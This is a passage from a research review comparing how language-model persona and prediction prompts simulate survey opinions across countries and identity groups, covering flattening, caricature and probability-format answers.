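The average-person prompt's high scores may reflect too little variation of opinion within each country rather than exaggerated differences between countries, because the measure ignores the order of the answer options. The scores therefore do not establish that the models placed the average German and the average Kenyan too far apart.

In a hypothetical example, 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10% of people in country A choose options 1 to 5 on a five-point scale, and country B has the same shares in reverse. The average answers are 2.5 and 3.5. A model answering as the average person gives 2 every time for A and 3 every time for B, so its averages also differ by one point. Yet the CDP is about 1,290%, because the simulated countries have no answers in common while the real ones overlap heavily. If the model had answered 3 for both countries, the CDP would have been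 0%.

Studies that compared national averages found flattening with similar prompts. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, simulated participants from 30 countries in the European Social Survey, using 42 questions and two small open models. With one model, Qwen 2.5-7B, the standard deviation of national averages was only 0.22 times the real one when personas specified only a country, and 0.28 times with full demographic profiles. Abels and colleagues asked Gemma-4-31B to answer as the average person of various countries and placed the results on a map of cultural values. The simulated countries fell short of the real countries' positions, and the simulated answers varied much less than those of real people.

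Very uniform answers within each country could explain both sets of findings, since they raise the CDP even when the averages are too close together. This explanation is only probable, because the studies used different models and questions.

The measure also doesn't account for direction, so a simulation that swapped Kenya's and Germany's answers would still score 100%. Wang found that Qwen ranked the countries roughly backwards on 11 of the 42 questions. The worst was whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, where the correlation with the real national averages was −0.82. Ten of the 11 questions had scales that ran against the direction of the question, and the prompt gave the scale only as digits. Describing the two ends of the scale in words removed most of the problem.

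Even a score near 100% can hide opposite errors. Gemma-3-4B's short profiles scored 99%, but they put Kenya almost twice as far from the common average as it really is, and Australia and India less than half as far. Their error was also high, at 0.331. Chae and colleagues warn against using the score as a general measure of quality.

### Predictions can flatten countries too

All three of Chae and colleagues' methods are persona prompts, so their results don't show whether a prediction prompt would do better. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) tested a prediction prompt against ratings from 25,422 people in 90 societies. They rated how appropriate 15 behaviours, such as arguing or reading a newspaper, are in each of 10 situations. The prompt asked the model to imagine people from a society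 giving these ratings and to estimate the average rating.

The estimates made societies look too similar. In the estimates from GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the spread between societies was 43% to 49% of the real spread. By Chae and colleagues' square rule, this would correspond to a CDP of roughly 20%, about as much flattening as the detailed personas showed. The comparison is loose because one measure uses averages and the other uses whole distributions.

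The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter. For a typical scenario, the correlation between estimated and real averages was only 0.23 to 0.33. The correlation was much higher for kissing and flirting, perhaps because people write more often about how countries differ on these than about how they differ on reading a newspaper.

Eriksson and colleagues tried several changes to the prompt. The flattening remained when they asked directly how appropriate a behaviour was in a society, instead of asking for a prediction of survey ratings, and when they used a scale from 0 to 100. Prompting in the local language helped modestly, but no model recovered the real differences between Algeria and Saudi Arabia in either English or Arabic. Within each society, the models' ratings varied more across scenarios than people's did, so the flattening between countries did not arise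 simply because the models avoided extreme numbers.

The human samples were not nationally representative, and about 70% of respondents were students, but this is unlikely to explain the weak correlations. When the team asked GPT-5 to predict university students' ratings and compared its estimates with actual students' ratings, the average correlation was 0.30, against 0.28 with the original prompt.

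A model asked to predict a group's opinion from the outside can therefore err by exaggerating or by flattening. Durmus and colleagues asked about "someone" from a country and found exaggerated probabilities for particular opinions, while Eriksson and colleagues asked for a group's average and found that the predicted differences between groups were too small. The wording of the request may have contributed to these different results, but the studies also used different models and topics.

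### The closest comparisons so far

*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) came closest to comparing the two requests directly. The study used 101 questions from the World Values Survey and 13 countries, in the languages of the interviews. The persona prompt was "Answer as if you are from [country]", and the prediction prompt was "How do you think someone from [country] would answer?"

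Each answer's score is its distance from the real national distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows how much each prompt reduced this distance compared with the model's ordinary English answers, which scored between 0.31 and 0.37.

| Model | Persona prompt | Prediction prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.059 | 0.075 |
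| Qwen3-235B | 0.020 | 0.034 |

The prediction prompt did better than the persona prompt in three models and made no difference in Claude. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini, it did better in all 13 countries. Gemini's result is less certain because Gemini gave usable answers to only 79% of questions under the prediction prompt, compared with 86% under the persona prompt.

The prediction prompt also moved answers further from the models' defaults, but this did not always make them more accurate. Qwen's answers for Britain, Canada and the United States became less accurate than its defaults. GPT-5.4's predictions broadly reproduced which countries are more religious, but exaggerated how far Argentina and Canada exceed the world average in support for gender equality. They also understated Britain's lead on the same topic and missed China's high trust in institutions.

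The comparison doesn't settle whether prediction reduces caricature. The models chose one answer per question, so their answers could not show disagreement within a country, and the team did not measure whether the overall spread between countries was right. Both prompts also ended by telling the model, if unsure, to choose the option that "best matches your view", so even the prediction prompt partly asked for a first-person answer.

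Two of the other studies found that voice made little difference. Wang used the same demographic profiles in a first-person prompt, which told Qwen to be the respondent, and a third-person prompt, which asked how that person would respond. Within a country, the average correlation with real individuals' answers was 0.027 for the first-person prompt and 0.029 for the third-person one, so both were almost useless for predicting individuals. Abels and colleagues varied the instruction before their questions and found only modest differences in the error of national averages. One version began "Predict how a realistic adult", and the best version told the model to adopt the persona's values as its own.

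### What a matched test would need

A matched test would change only the voice and keep the person, the answer format and the amount of information the same. One prompt could be "You are a person from Kenya. State the probability that you would choose each option." The other would be "State the probability that a person from Kenya would choose each option." A second pair could ask for a single answer, with the same number of runs for each voice. Comparing the two pairs would separate the effect of voice from the effect of asking for probabilities. A further prompt could ask what percentage of Kenyans would choose each option, to test the effect of moving from one person to a group.

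If the test included detailed profiles, researchers would need to draw them from each country's real population and use the same profiles whether the model was predicting the group's opinion or answering as a member of it. They would also need several wordings of each prompt, and scales with both ends described in words.

Scoring would require other measures besides the CDP. The spread of national averages would show whether countries were too close together, and the variety of answers within each country would show whether uniform answers had inflated the CDP. A correlation across countries would detect reversed rankings. Each prompt's error would also need to be compared with the error from giving every country the same average human distribution. Chae and colleagues have already calculated the human divergence for their questions and countries, so adding a prediction prompt to their experiment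 would require new model runs but no new survey.

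## Identity personas compared with what members and outsiders write

The surveys of national opinion show how far simulated groups are from real ones, but not whose description of a group the model reproduces. When Durmus and colleagues' model exaggerated how many Russians disapprove of sex between unmarried adults, it may have drawn on what Russians write, or on what foreigners write about Russia. Comparing a model's longer written answers with texts by members of the group and by outsiders imitating them can help researchers tell which. *Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023), an early comparison of this kind, used texts in which Black and White Americans had described themselves twice, once with their own race and once with an imagined one.

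### Why a persona might sound like an outsider

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, give a reason to expect identity personas to resemble what outsiders write about a group. Web text seldom records who wrote it. A blind woman who complains online about her landlord will usually not mention that she is blind, so a model trained on her post learns nothing from it about blind people. The words "a blind person" appear mainly in text about blindness, whose writer may be blind or may be a relative, doctor or journalist. Wang and colleagues think that outsiders write at least as much of this text as members do. A prompt that names the group therefore draws on text about the group, and the training data doesn't mark which of that text members wrote.

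If this is right, a persona should resemble an outsider's imitation, and it should bring up its identity even when the question is about something else. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to answer a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, its answer mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border".

Wang and colleagues' other premise is that cross-entropy, the penalty used to train language models, erases differences within a group because it rewards the likeliest text. The penalty for each token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

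Taken alone, this doesn't follow. Suppose that 70% of texts continue in one way and 30% in another, and that the model gives the commoner continuation a probability of p. The average penalty is

−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p)

This is smallest when p is 0.7 rather than 1, so a model that fitted the data perfectly would give the minority its true share. The loss of variety more probably comes from the later training of chat models. Wang and colleagues suggest that this training made the GPT models' answers especially uniform. Missing information about who wrote each text may also contribute, because texts that name a group cover a narrower range of subjects than texts its members write.

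Wang and colleagues expect newer models to have the same faults as long as companies train them in the usual way on ordinary web text. This prediction doesn't cover models trained on data that records who wrote each text.

### Members, outsiders and four models

To test the argument, they recruited 3,200 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The study covered 16 identities:

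- Black, White and Asian people
- women, men and non-binary people
- Black women, Black men, White women and White men
- Baby Boomers, Millennials and Generation Z
- people with attention deficit disorder, with impaired vision and with no disability

For each identity, 100 members answered as themselves and 100 outsiders imitated a member. An outsider could share part of the identity. For example, 39 of the 100 people who imitated White women were White.

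In July and August 2023, the team ran GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two open 7-billion-parameter models, Llama-2-Chat and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored. The prompt was "Speak from the perspective of [identity] living in America", and each model answered every question 100 times per identity.

One question asked what it is like to be a member of the group in American society today. Two asked for views on political topics, such as healthcare or gun regulation, on which real survey answers differ most between the groups being compared. Three short tasks asked racial groups to judge whether a message was toxic, or gender groups to rewrite a complaint in positive terms. Another three questions instead tested whether naming identities widens the range of a model's answers.

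The team measured whether each model's answers were closer to the members' or to the outsiders'. They first deleted phrases such as "Black person", so that a persona could not match members merely by naming the group. They then compared the texts' words and word pairs, numerical representations of their meaning, and their positions on a five-point scale (for example, from conservative to liberal), using two measures for each, six in all.

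The table shows the number of comparisons in which the model's answers were significantly closer to outsiders' answers than to members'. Each measure is counted once for each of the four models, and the political column covers two questions.

| Persona | Life in American society (of 24) | Political opinions (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 | 15 |
| Non-binary person | 16 | 32 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |

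On the political questions, the answers of the Generation Z (27 of 48) and women (26 of 48) personas also tended to be closer to what outsiders wrote than to what members wrote. On the short tasks, naming an identity hardly changed the models' answers, and the personas showed no such tendency.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the affected groups are those that outsiders mention more often than members do. White Americans rarely remark on their own race because they see it as the norm, while other people often discuss non-binary people and people with impaired vision. The team did not check who writes the text that names each group, so this explanation is a guess that fits the results.

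Counts like 23 out of 24 make the findings look stronger than they are. The six measures describe the same texts, so they are not independent, and a statistically significant difference can be small. Members and outsiders also often wrote such similar things that the team could not detect a difference between them. In those cases, a persona can be slightly closer to the outsiders without being far from the members. The human texts differed more clearly for Black people and Black women, but the team does not single out these personas as sounding like outsiders.

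Some participants had probably used a language model to write their answers. One of the researchers checked eight sets of answers to the question about life in America for signs of this, and found eight likely cases among the 100 outsiders imitating women and none among the 100 women. For non-binary people, there were six among the outsiders and two among the members. The team left these answers in, which would make the outsiders' answers more like the models' for two of the groups. The effect on averages is probably small, but it could be larger on measures based on the closest human answer.

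The resemblance may also have a simpler explanation. Wang and colleagues note that many members' answers were full of emotional and personal anecdotes. Outsiders have no such memories and must write in generalities, as must a model given only a label. The two could therefore sound alike even if the model had learned nothing from outsiders.

The models made the groups differ from each other even more than the human imitators did, so a persona is not simply a copy of an outsider's imitation either.

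Prompting with names partly tests the argument about authorship, because web text often shows the writer's name. Replacing "a Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre usually brought Black personas' answers closer to those of group members, though not in every model, and the improvement was smaller for White personas. The rest of the prompt also changed, from "Speak from the perspective of" to "You are [name]. Speak exactly like you are [name]". In a separate check using the label "a Black woman" and a question about holidays, the two wordings produced similar answers in GPT-4 but clearly different ones in GPT-3.5. The change in wording may therefore account for some of the improvement, at least in GPT-3.5.

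### Less variety than among members

The evidence that models flatten differences within groups is much stronger. All four models gave less varied answers than real members on nearly every measure. In 100 answers to the same question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of the five positions on the scale. Asked about life as a non-binary person, the models kept mentioning how hard it is to have one's pronouns ignored. Real participants disagreed about pronouns, and one used both "he" and "they".

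The team tried to restore variety by raising the temperature. At temperature T, the software raises every token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a model gives one token 99% and another 1%, a temperature of 1.4 raises the rarer one only to 3.6%. But the change applies to every token, so a long answer accumulates unlikely words even when it still expresses the usual opinion. At 1.4, GPT-4 began to write nonsense. Its answers contained more unusual words and word pairs than people's answers, but remained less varied on the three other measures.

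Some researchers include identities in prompts only to get a wider range of ideas, for example about what could go wrong with a new product. They do not need labels such as "Black woman" for this, because random personas with details like a cat named George, and even astrological signs, widened the range at least as much. The identity labels also made GPT-4 write in stereotyped ways. In a reply to a friend's post, it wrote "Hey girl!" as a Black woman and "Hey buddy" as a White man.

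### Measuring caricature without human answers

Few researchers can recruit 3,200 people to check a simulation, but *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) had already proposed a method that uses only text from the model. The name stands for context, model, persona and topic, the four choices that define a simulation. The method looks for text that is recognisable as the persona's and focuses on the persona's typical features instead of the topic. It measures caricature relative to the model's other writing, not in the strict sense.

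GPT-4 wrote as 14 personas, covering race, gender, age and political ideology, and as a neutral "person". In one setting, it was given the third-person prompt "A [persona] posted the following comment on [topic] to an online forum:". In the other, it continued an interview in which the speaker had said "I am [persona]". It wrote 100 texts for each combination of persona and topic.

The first test, individuation, measures whether the persona's texts differ recognisably from the neutral person's texts on the same topic. A computer program learns to tell the two apart. If it does no better than chance (50%), there is no caricature. On average, it did better than chance for every persona. In the interviews, it was right more than 95% of the time for every persona, so the test could not show which personas were the worst.

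The test of exaggeration needs two kinds of reference text: the neutral person writing on the topic, and the persona writing with no topic at all. The researchers find the words that distinguish the two, much as researchers find marked words, and use them to define a scale running from the topic to the persona. They then place the persona's texts about the topic on this scale:

exaggeration = (s − n) / (a − n)

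Here s is the average position of the persona's texts on the topic, n is that of the neutral person's texts, and a is that of the persona's texts with no topic. A score of 0 means the persona writes about the topic as the neutral person does, and a score of 1 means it writes as if its only topic were itself.

In one example, GPT-4 wrote forum comments on how to read guitar music. Answering as a man, it praised the clear explanations in a guide for beginners, but answering as a non-binary person, it described learning to read music as a form of self-expression that "transcends the limits of gender".

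Non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas had the highest exaggeration scores in the forum. In the interviews, non-binary, Hispanic, 80-year-old, conservative and Middle Eastern personas had the highest scores. Man and woman personas generally had the lowest. Lutz and colleagues later found a similar pattern in the five newer models they tested. Non-binary personas wrote the least varied self-descriptions and used the most marked words, and Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas also did badly on both measures.

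Broad, uncontroversial topics produced more caricature than contentious ones. Health, philosophy and religion, education, relationships, and finance produced the most. Cheng and colleagues also wrote prompts that ranged from the single word "health" to a long question about what had helped someone's mental health during a very dark period. Exaggeration fell as the prompts became more specific. A broad topic gives the model little to write about, so it may draw on the persona's label for content.

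A low exaggeration score doesn't mean that a text is free of stereotypes. Simulated women had low scores, yet when given no topic, the simulated woman wrote enthusiastically about her new vacuum cleaner. Researchers also can't use this method to find out whether real members of a group would mention their identity as often as the persona does. They would need texts written by people, which Wang and colleagues had.

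### Newer comparisons with members and outsiders

Democrats and Republicans often misjudge each other, so party politics offers another way to separate members from outsiders. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) asked 500 partisans for their own attitudes to environmentally friendly consumption and for their guesses about a typical member of the other party. They then gave GPT-4o the same six items and told it to answer as a typical member of each party. Scores run from 1 to 5, and the table gives the errors in standard deviations.

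| Party | Members' average | Persona's average | Persona's error | Other party's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 3.73 | 3.08 | 0.61 | 1.49 |
| Democrats | 4.15 | 4.58 | 0.56 | 0.24 |

Both personas were more extreme than the people they represented. The real parties differed by 0.42 points and the personas by 1.49, about 3.5 times as much. This exaggeration of a real difference is caricature in the strict sense. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports the same kind of exaggeration for recent models on other survey topics.

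But the personas' answers differed from the other party's guesses. The simulated Republican was much closer to real Republicans than Democrats' guesses were, while the simulated Democrat was apparently further from real Democrats than Republicans' guesses were. A model can be trained on a great deal of writing by Republicans that the average Democrat has not read, so its errors need not match those of outsiders. The comparison covered one topic and one model, and it used ratings, so it did not test whether the personas' language would sound authentic.

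Kang and colleagues asked questions about the two parties and found that earlier persona methods did not reproduce the differences between members' and outsiders' views. Their own method, which uses long backstories, brought the simulated answers closer to human ones, reducing the Wasserstein distance by up to 87%. A base model wrote the backstories by answering open-ended interview questions, and a second model rejected answers that contradicted the story so far.

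This improvement fits Wang and colleagues' argument, since a first-person life story resembles what a member would write more than a label does. It doesn't prove the argument, because the backstories also made the prompts far longer and more detailed. Kang and colleagues found that both the length and the consistency of a story mattered.

### Is an open prediction any better?

If a persona already gives an outsider's view, perhaps researchers should ask for that view openly, with a question such as "What would non-binary people say about this?" They would probably lose little, and readers could treat the answer as a prediction, which may be wrong, instead of as the testimony of a non-binary person who doesn't exist.

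Wang and colleagues object to personas partly because of a long history of outsiders speaking for marginalised groups. They mention researchers who simulated blindness by blindfolding sighted people, and relatives and carers who pressed for medical treatment when autistic people wanted less stigma. A prediction at least isn't presented as coming from the group, but it still leaves members out if researchers use it instead of asking them.

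How much is lost by replacing a persona with a summary from outside the group depends on the persona. In Wang and colleagues' study, only some personas gave answers that were clearly closer to what outsiders write than to what members write, and names and backstories can bring a persona closer to members. An outside summary could then lose what the persona had captured of how members speak and the reasons they give.

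A correctly labeled prediction can still be inaccurate. A model relies on the same training text whether it predicts a group's opinion or answers as a member, so if outsiders wrote most of what it learned about the group, both answers can contain the same mistakes. *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (2025) describes research on risky choices in which models matched what people expected others to choose better than what people actually chose. A model that has learned such expectations can still repeat them when asked for a prediction.

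In one experiment, predictions separated groups far more sharply than personas did. Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026), in *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, showed inkblots and abstract art to people and two models, and asked what objects, concepts and feeling each image brought to mind. Some people answered for themselves, and others predicted the answers of two contrasting groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. The models did the first task with persona prompts ("You are a Republican") and the second with prediction prompts.

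The researchers then had GPT-4o mini guess which group each set of words belonged to. The table shows how often it guessed correctly, where 50% is chance.

| Source of the words | Party | Gender | Extrovert or introvert | City or country | Morning or night person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, for themselves | 49% | 54% | 60% | 51% | 52% |
| People, predicting | 65% | 75% | 77% | 75% | 78% |
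| GPT-4o mini, persona | 51% | 51% | 77% | 56% | 65% |
| GPT-4o mini, predicting | 90% | 85% | 100% | 95% | 97% |
| Llama-3.2-11B, persona | 64% | 60% | 81% | 73% | 65% |
| Llama-3.2-11B, predicting | 79% | 90% | 97% | 95% | 86% |

Real group membership had almost no effect on what people saw in the images. Human predictors exaggerated the weak tendencies that existed, but the models predicted sharp differences between groups that bore little relation to real answers, which Zhao and colleagues call "stereotype hallucination". The personas' answers differed little between groups, which was closer to the real pattern, except on personality, but they varied too little within each group. Even when GPT-4o mini received a participant's real answers to three images and had to supply the fourth, its answers varied less than people's did.

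The comparison between the two requests is confounded by other differences between the prompts. The prediction task asked about both groups and began with a false statement that research had found significant differences between them, which likely encourages stereotypes. The persona prompt named only one group and contained no such statement. Both models are also small and outdated. Zhao and colleagues chose the images because they have no established meaning for any group.

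A model can draw on more data when it predicts opinion on topics that pollsters cover, because its training text then includes figures collected from members themselves. This may partly explain why prediction prompts did better than personas in three of Wedgwood and colleagues' four models. There are few published percentages for a model to recall about what it is like to be blind in America. Wang and colleagues did not include a prediction prompt, so we can't tell from their study whether one would have come closer to the members' answers.

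## One answer or a set of probabilities in two large surveys

A question such as "What percentage of Republicans would choose each option?" may get accurate answers simply because it asks for percentages. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng tested the effect of the output format almost in isolation. They gave four models the demographic profiles of real survey respondents and asked for either one answer or a probability for every option.

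The study used ten questions from the US General Social Survey, on subjects such as happiness, abortion and confidence in banks, and 14,704 people who had answered that survey between 2016 and 2024. From the World Values Survey, it used 16 questions and 91,774 people in 63 countries. An American profile listed age, sex, race, highest degree, region, political views and party. A profile from the world survey listed age group, sex, education, type of settlement and country. The models answered for about 100 respondents per question, twice under each prompt.

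The single-answer prompt opens with "You are simulating a single", followed by a word for the respondent and the profile. The next instruction is to "predict how this specific person would answer the following survey question" and reply with one letter or number. The distribution prompt opens with "Consider a" and includes the same profile. It continues with "Estimate the probability that this respondent would choose each answer option" and requires a list of probabilities in JSON, a standard data format.

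The first prompt asks the model to predict another person's answer, so it isn't a persona prompt despite its opening words. Both prompts use the outside voice, supply the same facts and deal with one profile at a time. They differ only in their output and, slightly, in their openings. The experiment therefore can't show whether predicting a Republican's answer works better than answering as a Republican.

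### Closer totals

The table gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the simulated and human answers. An asterisk marks results where at least 40% of the replies were unusable.

| Model | US survey, one answer | US survey, probabilities | World survey, one answer | World survey, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.090 | 0.011 | 0.382 | 0.046* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.082 | 0.017 | 0.274 | 0.037 |
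| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.056 | 0.023* | 0.232 | 0.130* |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.072 | 0.016 | 0.293 | 0.046 |

On the US survey, using a set of probabilities instead of one answer lowered the divergence from 0.056–0.090 to 0.011–0.023. On the world survey, excluding Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 0.274–0.382 to 0.037–0.046. The divergence shrinks roughly with the square of the gap it measures, so Sonnet's fall from 0.082 to 0.017 means the gap a little more than halved. Weighting the sampled people to match the population hardly changed the results.

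Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, isolated the effect of the output format more completely. They tested 14 "decision models", a new kind of language model that returns a probability for each point on a scale and writes no text. The models received the profiles of 100 Lithuanian employees and 68 questionnaire items about work. When the researchers averaged the probabilities over all the employees, the divergence from the human answers was between 0.037 and 0.156. When they rounded each employee's expected score to one answer, the divergence was between 0.218 and 0.411. The prompt and the model's output were identical in both cases, so the whole increase came from reducing the probabilities to one answer.

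### Why single answers leave people out

With the single-answer prompt, a model almost always gives the same answer for the same profile. On the US survey, Sonnet's answer changed between two runs only 1.1% of the time and Haiku's 2.6%, even at a temperature of 1. Real people with similar profiles disagree far more. The most common answer among people of the same degree, race, sex and political views matched the answers of only about 59% of respondents.

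An answer that is seldom the most likely one for any profile therefore almost disappears from the simulated total. In Huang and Lee's study of vaccine attitudes, 26% of the real respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that vaccines are safe. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave this answer for 5% of respondents, Gemini 3 Flash for 1% and GPT-5.4-mini for none. A regression using the same six facts about each person also produced less varied answers than people did, because it too picked one answer per person.

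A model may still be able to state the distribution that its single answers fail to reproduce. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared three kinds of output: the probabilities the model assigned to the answer letters, a sequence of 30 letters it wrote as if 30 people had answered, and a percentage it stated for each option. The study used 200 questions from US and international opinion surveys, and 346 people's ratings of how likely they were to read each of a set of books. The prompts concerned a whole group, such as Democrats, and half also included the group's real answers to five similar questions.

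The table gives the average total variation distance from the human answers. It leaves out two models whose token probabilities the study did not report.

| Model | Stated percentages | 30 sampled answers | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

The token probabilities did worse than giving every option an equal share, which would have scored 0.363. Stated percentages did best in all five models. Part of their lead over the 30 answers is sampling error, because even 30 random draws from the true distribution would miss it by 0.115 on average. People who estimated the same percentages for the US questions and the books scored 0.250, worse than four of the five models. They are a weak baseline, since Americans are known to misjudge the other party.

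A simpler test shows that ignorance of public opinion can't fully explain the poor token probabilities. Meister and colleagues told a model to flip a biased coin and gave the chance of heads in the prompt. The probabilities the model assigned to "H" and "T" were still far from that chance, but the percentages it stated and its sequences of 30 flips came much closer.

The likely reason is that the two kinds of reply use the model's probabilities differently. If the reply is a single letter, a split in public opinion can only appear as uncertainty about which letter to write, and chat training tends to remove that uncertainty. If the reply is "55%", the text itself states the split, and the model can write it with near certainty. A sequence of letters falls between the two because, unlike separate single answers, each letter can depend on the earlier ones. After a long run of As, the model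 can add a B.

A model's token probabilities and its stated percentages can disagree about which answer is the most popular. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) asked three open models about countries in the World Values Survey, and the two outputs disagreed in this way on 37% of questions, averaged over the models. Neither output was consistently better at identifying the most common human answer. The stated percentages did better overall because their spread across the options was closer to that of the human answers. On a scale where 0 means that everyone agrees and 1 means that all options are equally popular, the human answers scored 0.77, the token probabilities between 0.17 and 0.51, and the stated percentages between 0.83 and 0.87.

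Stated percentages are thus somewhat too even, which can improve a model's score by accident. When the prompt named no country, Mongolia was the second-closest match to one model's percentages among 66 countries and regions, because Mongolians' answers were spread almost evenly over the options. Some of the improvement that Chen and colleagues found on the world survey, where many questions have ten options, could have the same cause. Comparing the models with a baseline that gives every option an equal share, as Meister and colleagues did, would show how much.

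### A lookup table as the yardstick

The models were still not good at predicting individuals, even though their totals had improved. Chen and colleagues compared them with a demographic lookup table built from the real answers of half the respondents. For each American in the other half, the table gives the most common answer among people with the same degree, race, sex and political views. If there are fewer than 20 such people, it matches on degree and race only, and if there are still too few, it gives the most common answer overall. For the world survey, it matches on country, education and age group, or on country alone if there are too few people.

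On the US survey, the table gave the right answer for 58.9% of people. The models were right for 50% to 59% with the single-answer prompt, and for 51% to 59% when the researchers took the option with the highest stated probability. On the world survey, the table was right for 38.8% of people, while the models were right for 17% to 25% with single answers and 18% to 28% with probabilities. No model beat the table on either survey. A logistic regression on the full US profiles did better than the table, at 62.2%.

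Scoring by exact matches makes the world results look worse than they are, because a guess of 7 counts as wrong when the person answered 8. Sonnet was still worse than the table on two other measures, but only slightly. Its single answers missed by 1.84 scale points on average, and the table's missed by 1.74. Its log-loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the person's real answer, was 1.88, and the table's was 1.85.

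The table is also hard to beat because it uses thousands of real answers to the same question that the model has to predict. A researcher piloting a new question has no such answers. The comparison shows that the models add no information about individuals where such data exist, but they could still be useful where there are none.

Newer models have not clearly outperformed simple statistical methods. Huang and Lee found that three models agreed less with individuals than a regression did in four of six comparisons, and about equally in the other two. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared models with an even simpler forecast, which ignored employees' profiles and gave each option a probability equal to the share of other employees who had chosen it. On a score that accounts for the order of the options, the decision models' probabilities were 6% to 55% worse than this forecast, and their single,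 rounded answers were 48% to 105% worse. A regression fitted to real answers improved on the simple forecast by only 1%, so the profiles contained little information about how a person would answer.

### Group membership still predicts too much

To measure caricature, Chen and colleagues subtracted the human eta-squared from the model's:

stereotyping index = η²(model) − η²(people)

A positive index means a trait such as political views explains more of the variation in the simulated answers than in the real ones. The table gives the median index across question-trait pairs. Asterisks again mark high rates of unusable replies.

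| Model | US survey, one answer | US survey, probabilities | World survey, one answer | World survey, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.048 | +0.059 | +0.087 | +0.056* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.081 | +0.104 | +0.107 | +0.103 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.026 | +0.026* | +0.030 | +0.376* |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.051 | +0.031 | +0.136 | +0.054 |

The median was positive for every model under both prompts. Asking for probabilities more than halved it for Llama-3.3-70B on the world survey but slightly raised it for both Claude models on the US survey. The figure of +0.376 comes from a single combination, so it means little. Asking for probabilities can therefore bring the totals much closer to the human ones while leaving the differences between groups as exaggerated as before.

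The most striking case is confidence in banks, where political views explained about 1.5% of the variation among real Americans but up to about 67% in the simulated answers. The share of real Americans with a great deal of confidence ranged only from 13% to 24% across seven categories of political views. On whether men should work while women take care of the home, political views explained about 10% of the variation among people and 60% to 69% in the models' answers.

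The smaller medians are less secure, because Chen and colleagues computed the human figure from the full survey and the model's from about 100 respondents per question. In small samples, eta-squared is above zero even when the groups don't differ. If answers are unrelated to group, its average value is

(number of groups − 1) / (number of answers − 1)

With seven political categories and 100 answers, this bias is 0.06, about as large as several medians in the table. It grows with the number of groups, so it could be severe when the groups are countries. The researchers' confidence intervals don't remove the bias, since they come from resampling the same 100 people. The bias is far too small to explain the result for banks.

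Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, avoided the problem by comparing human and simulated samples of the same size. They gave persona prompts to three newer models on up to three US surveys. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much variation among the personas as among people, while the same ratio between two human samples was 1.01 to 1.20, so small samples do not explain the exaggeration. Newer models also exaggerate, and the highest ratio came from GPT-6.1-Sol, the most advanced of the three.

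Models don't exaggerate the differences between groups on every trait. In *Necessary for What?* (2026), the median model's differences between groups were only about a fifth of the real size. A finding in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026) may help to reconcile the results. Simulated respondents with several identities answered mostly according to one of them, and the models tended to neglect race and religion. The same simulation could then exaggerate the differences between parties and understate those between racial groups.

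Asking for a distribution has also countered the stereotype that older people are lonelier. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (Li, Rettinger and Beyer, 2026) used a survey of France, Italy, Poland and Sweden in which young adults were lonelier than people over 65. In France, the older group scored 1.00 point lower on a loneliness scale from 3 to 9. When Mistral Small 4 answered as individual French respondents, its older group scored 0.93 points higher. When it estimated the distribution of scores for each age group, the older group scored 0.08 points lower, a gap in the right direction but much too small. Its estimated distributions also came closer to the real age gap in the other three countries, as did GPT-5.6 Terra's in all four. DeepSeek V4 Flash's gave more accurate averages for each age group but a less accurate gap between them. The prompts changed both whether the model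 answered as a respondent and whether it gave a distribution, so either change could have caused the improvement.

### Choosing a group to target

Companies and campaigns use simulated respondents to decide which part of the public to address, and exaggerated differences between groups can change that decision. Chen and colleagues computed the share of each group that gave answers at the high end of the scale, then compared the groups with the highest and lowest shares. With Sonnet's single answers, the median gap was 2.3 times the real one on the US survey and 2.5 times on the world survey. The group with the highest share in Sonnet's answers differed from the real one in 50% of the US cases and 72% of the world cases.

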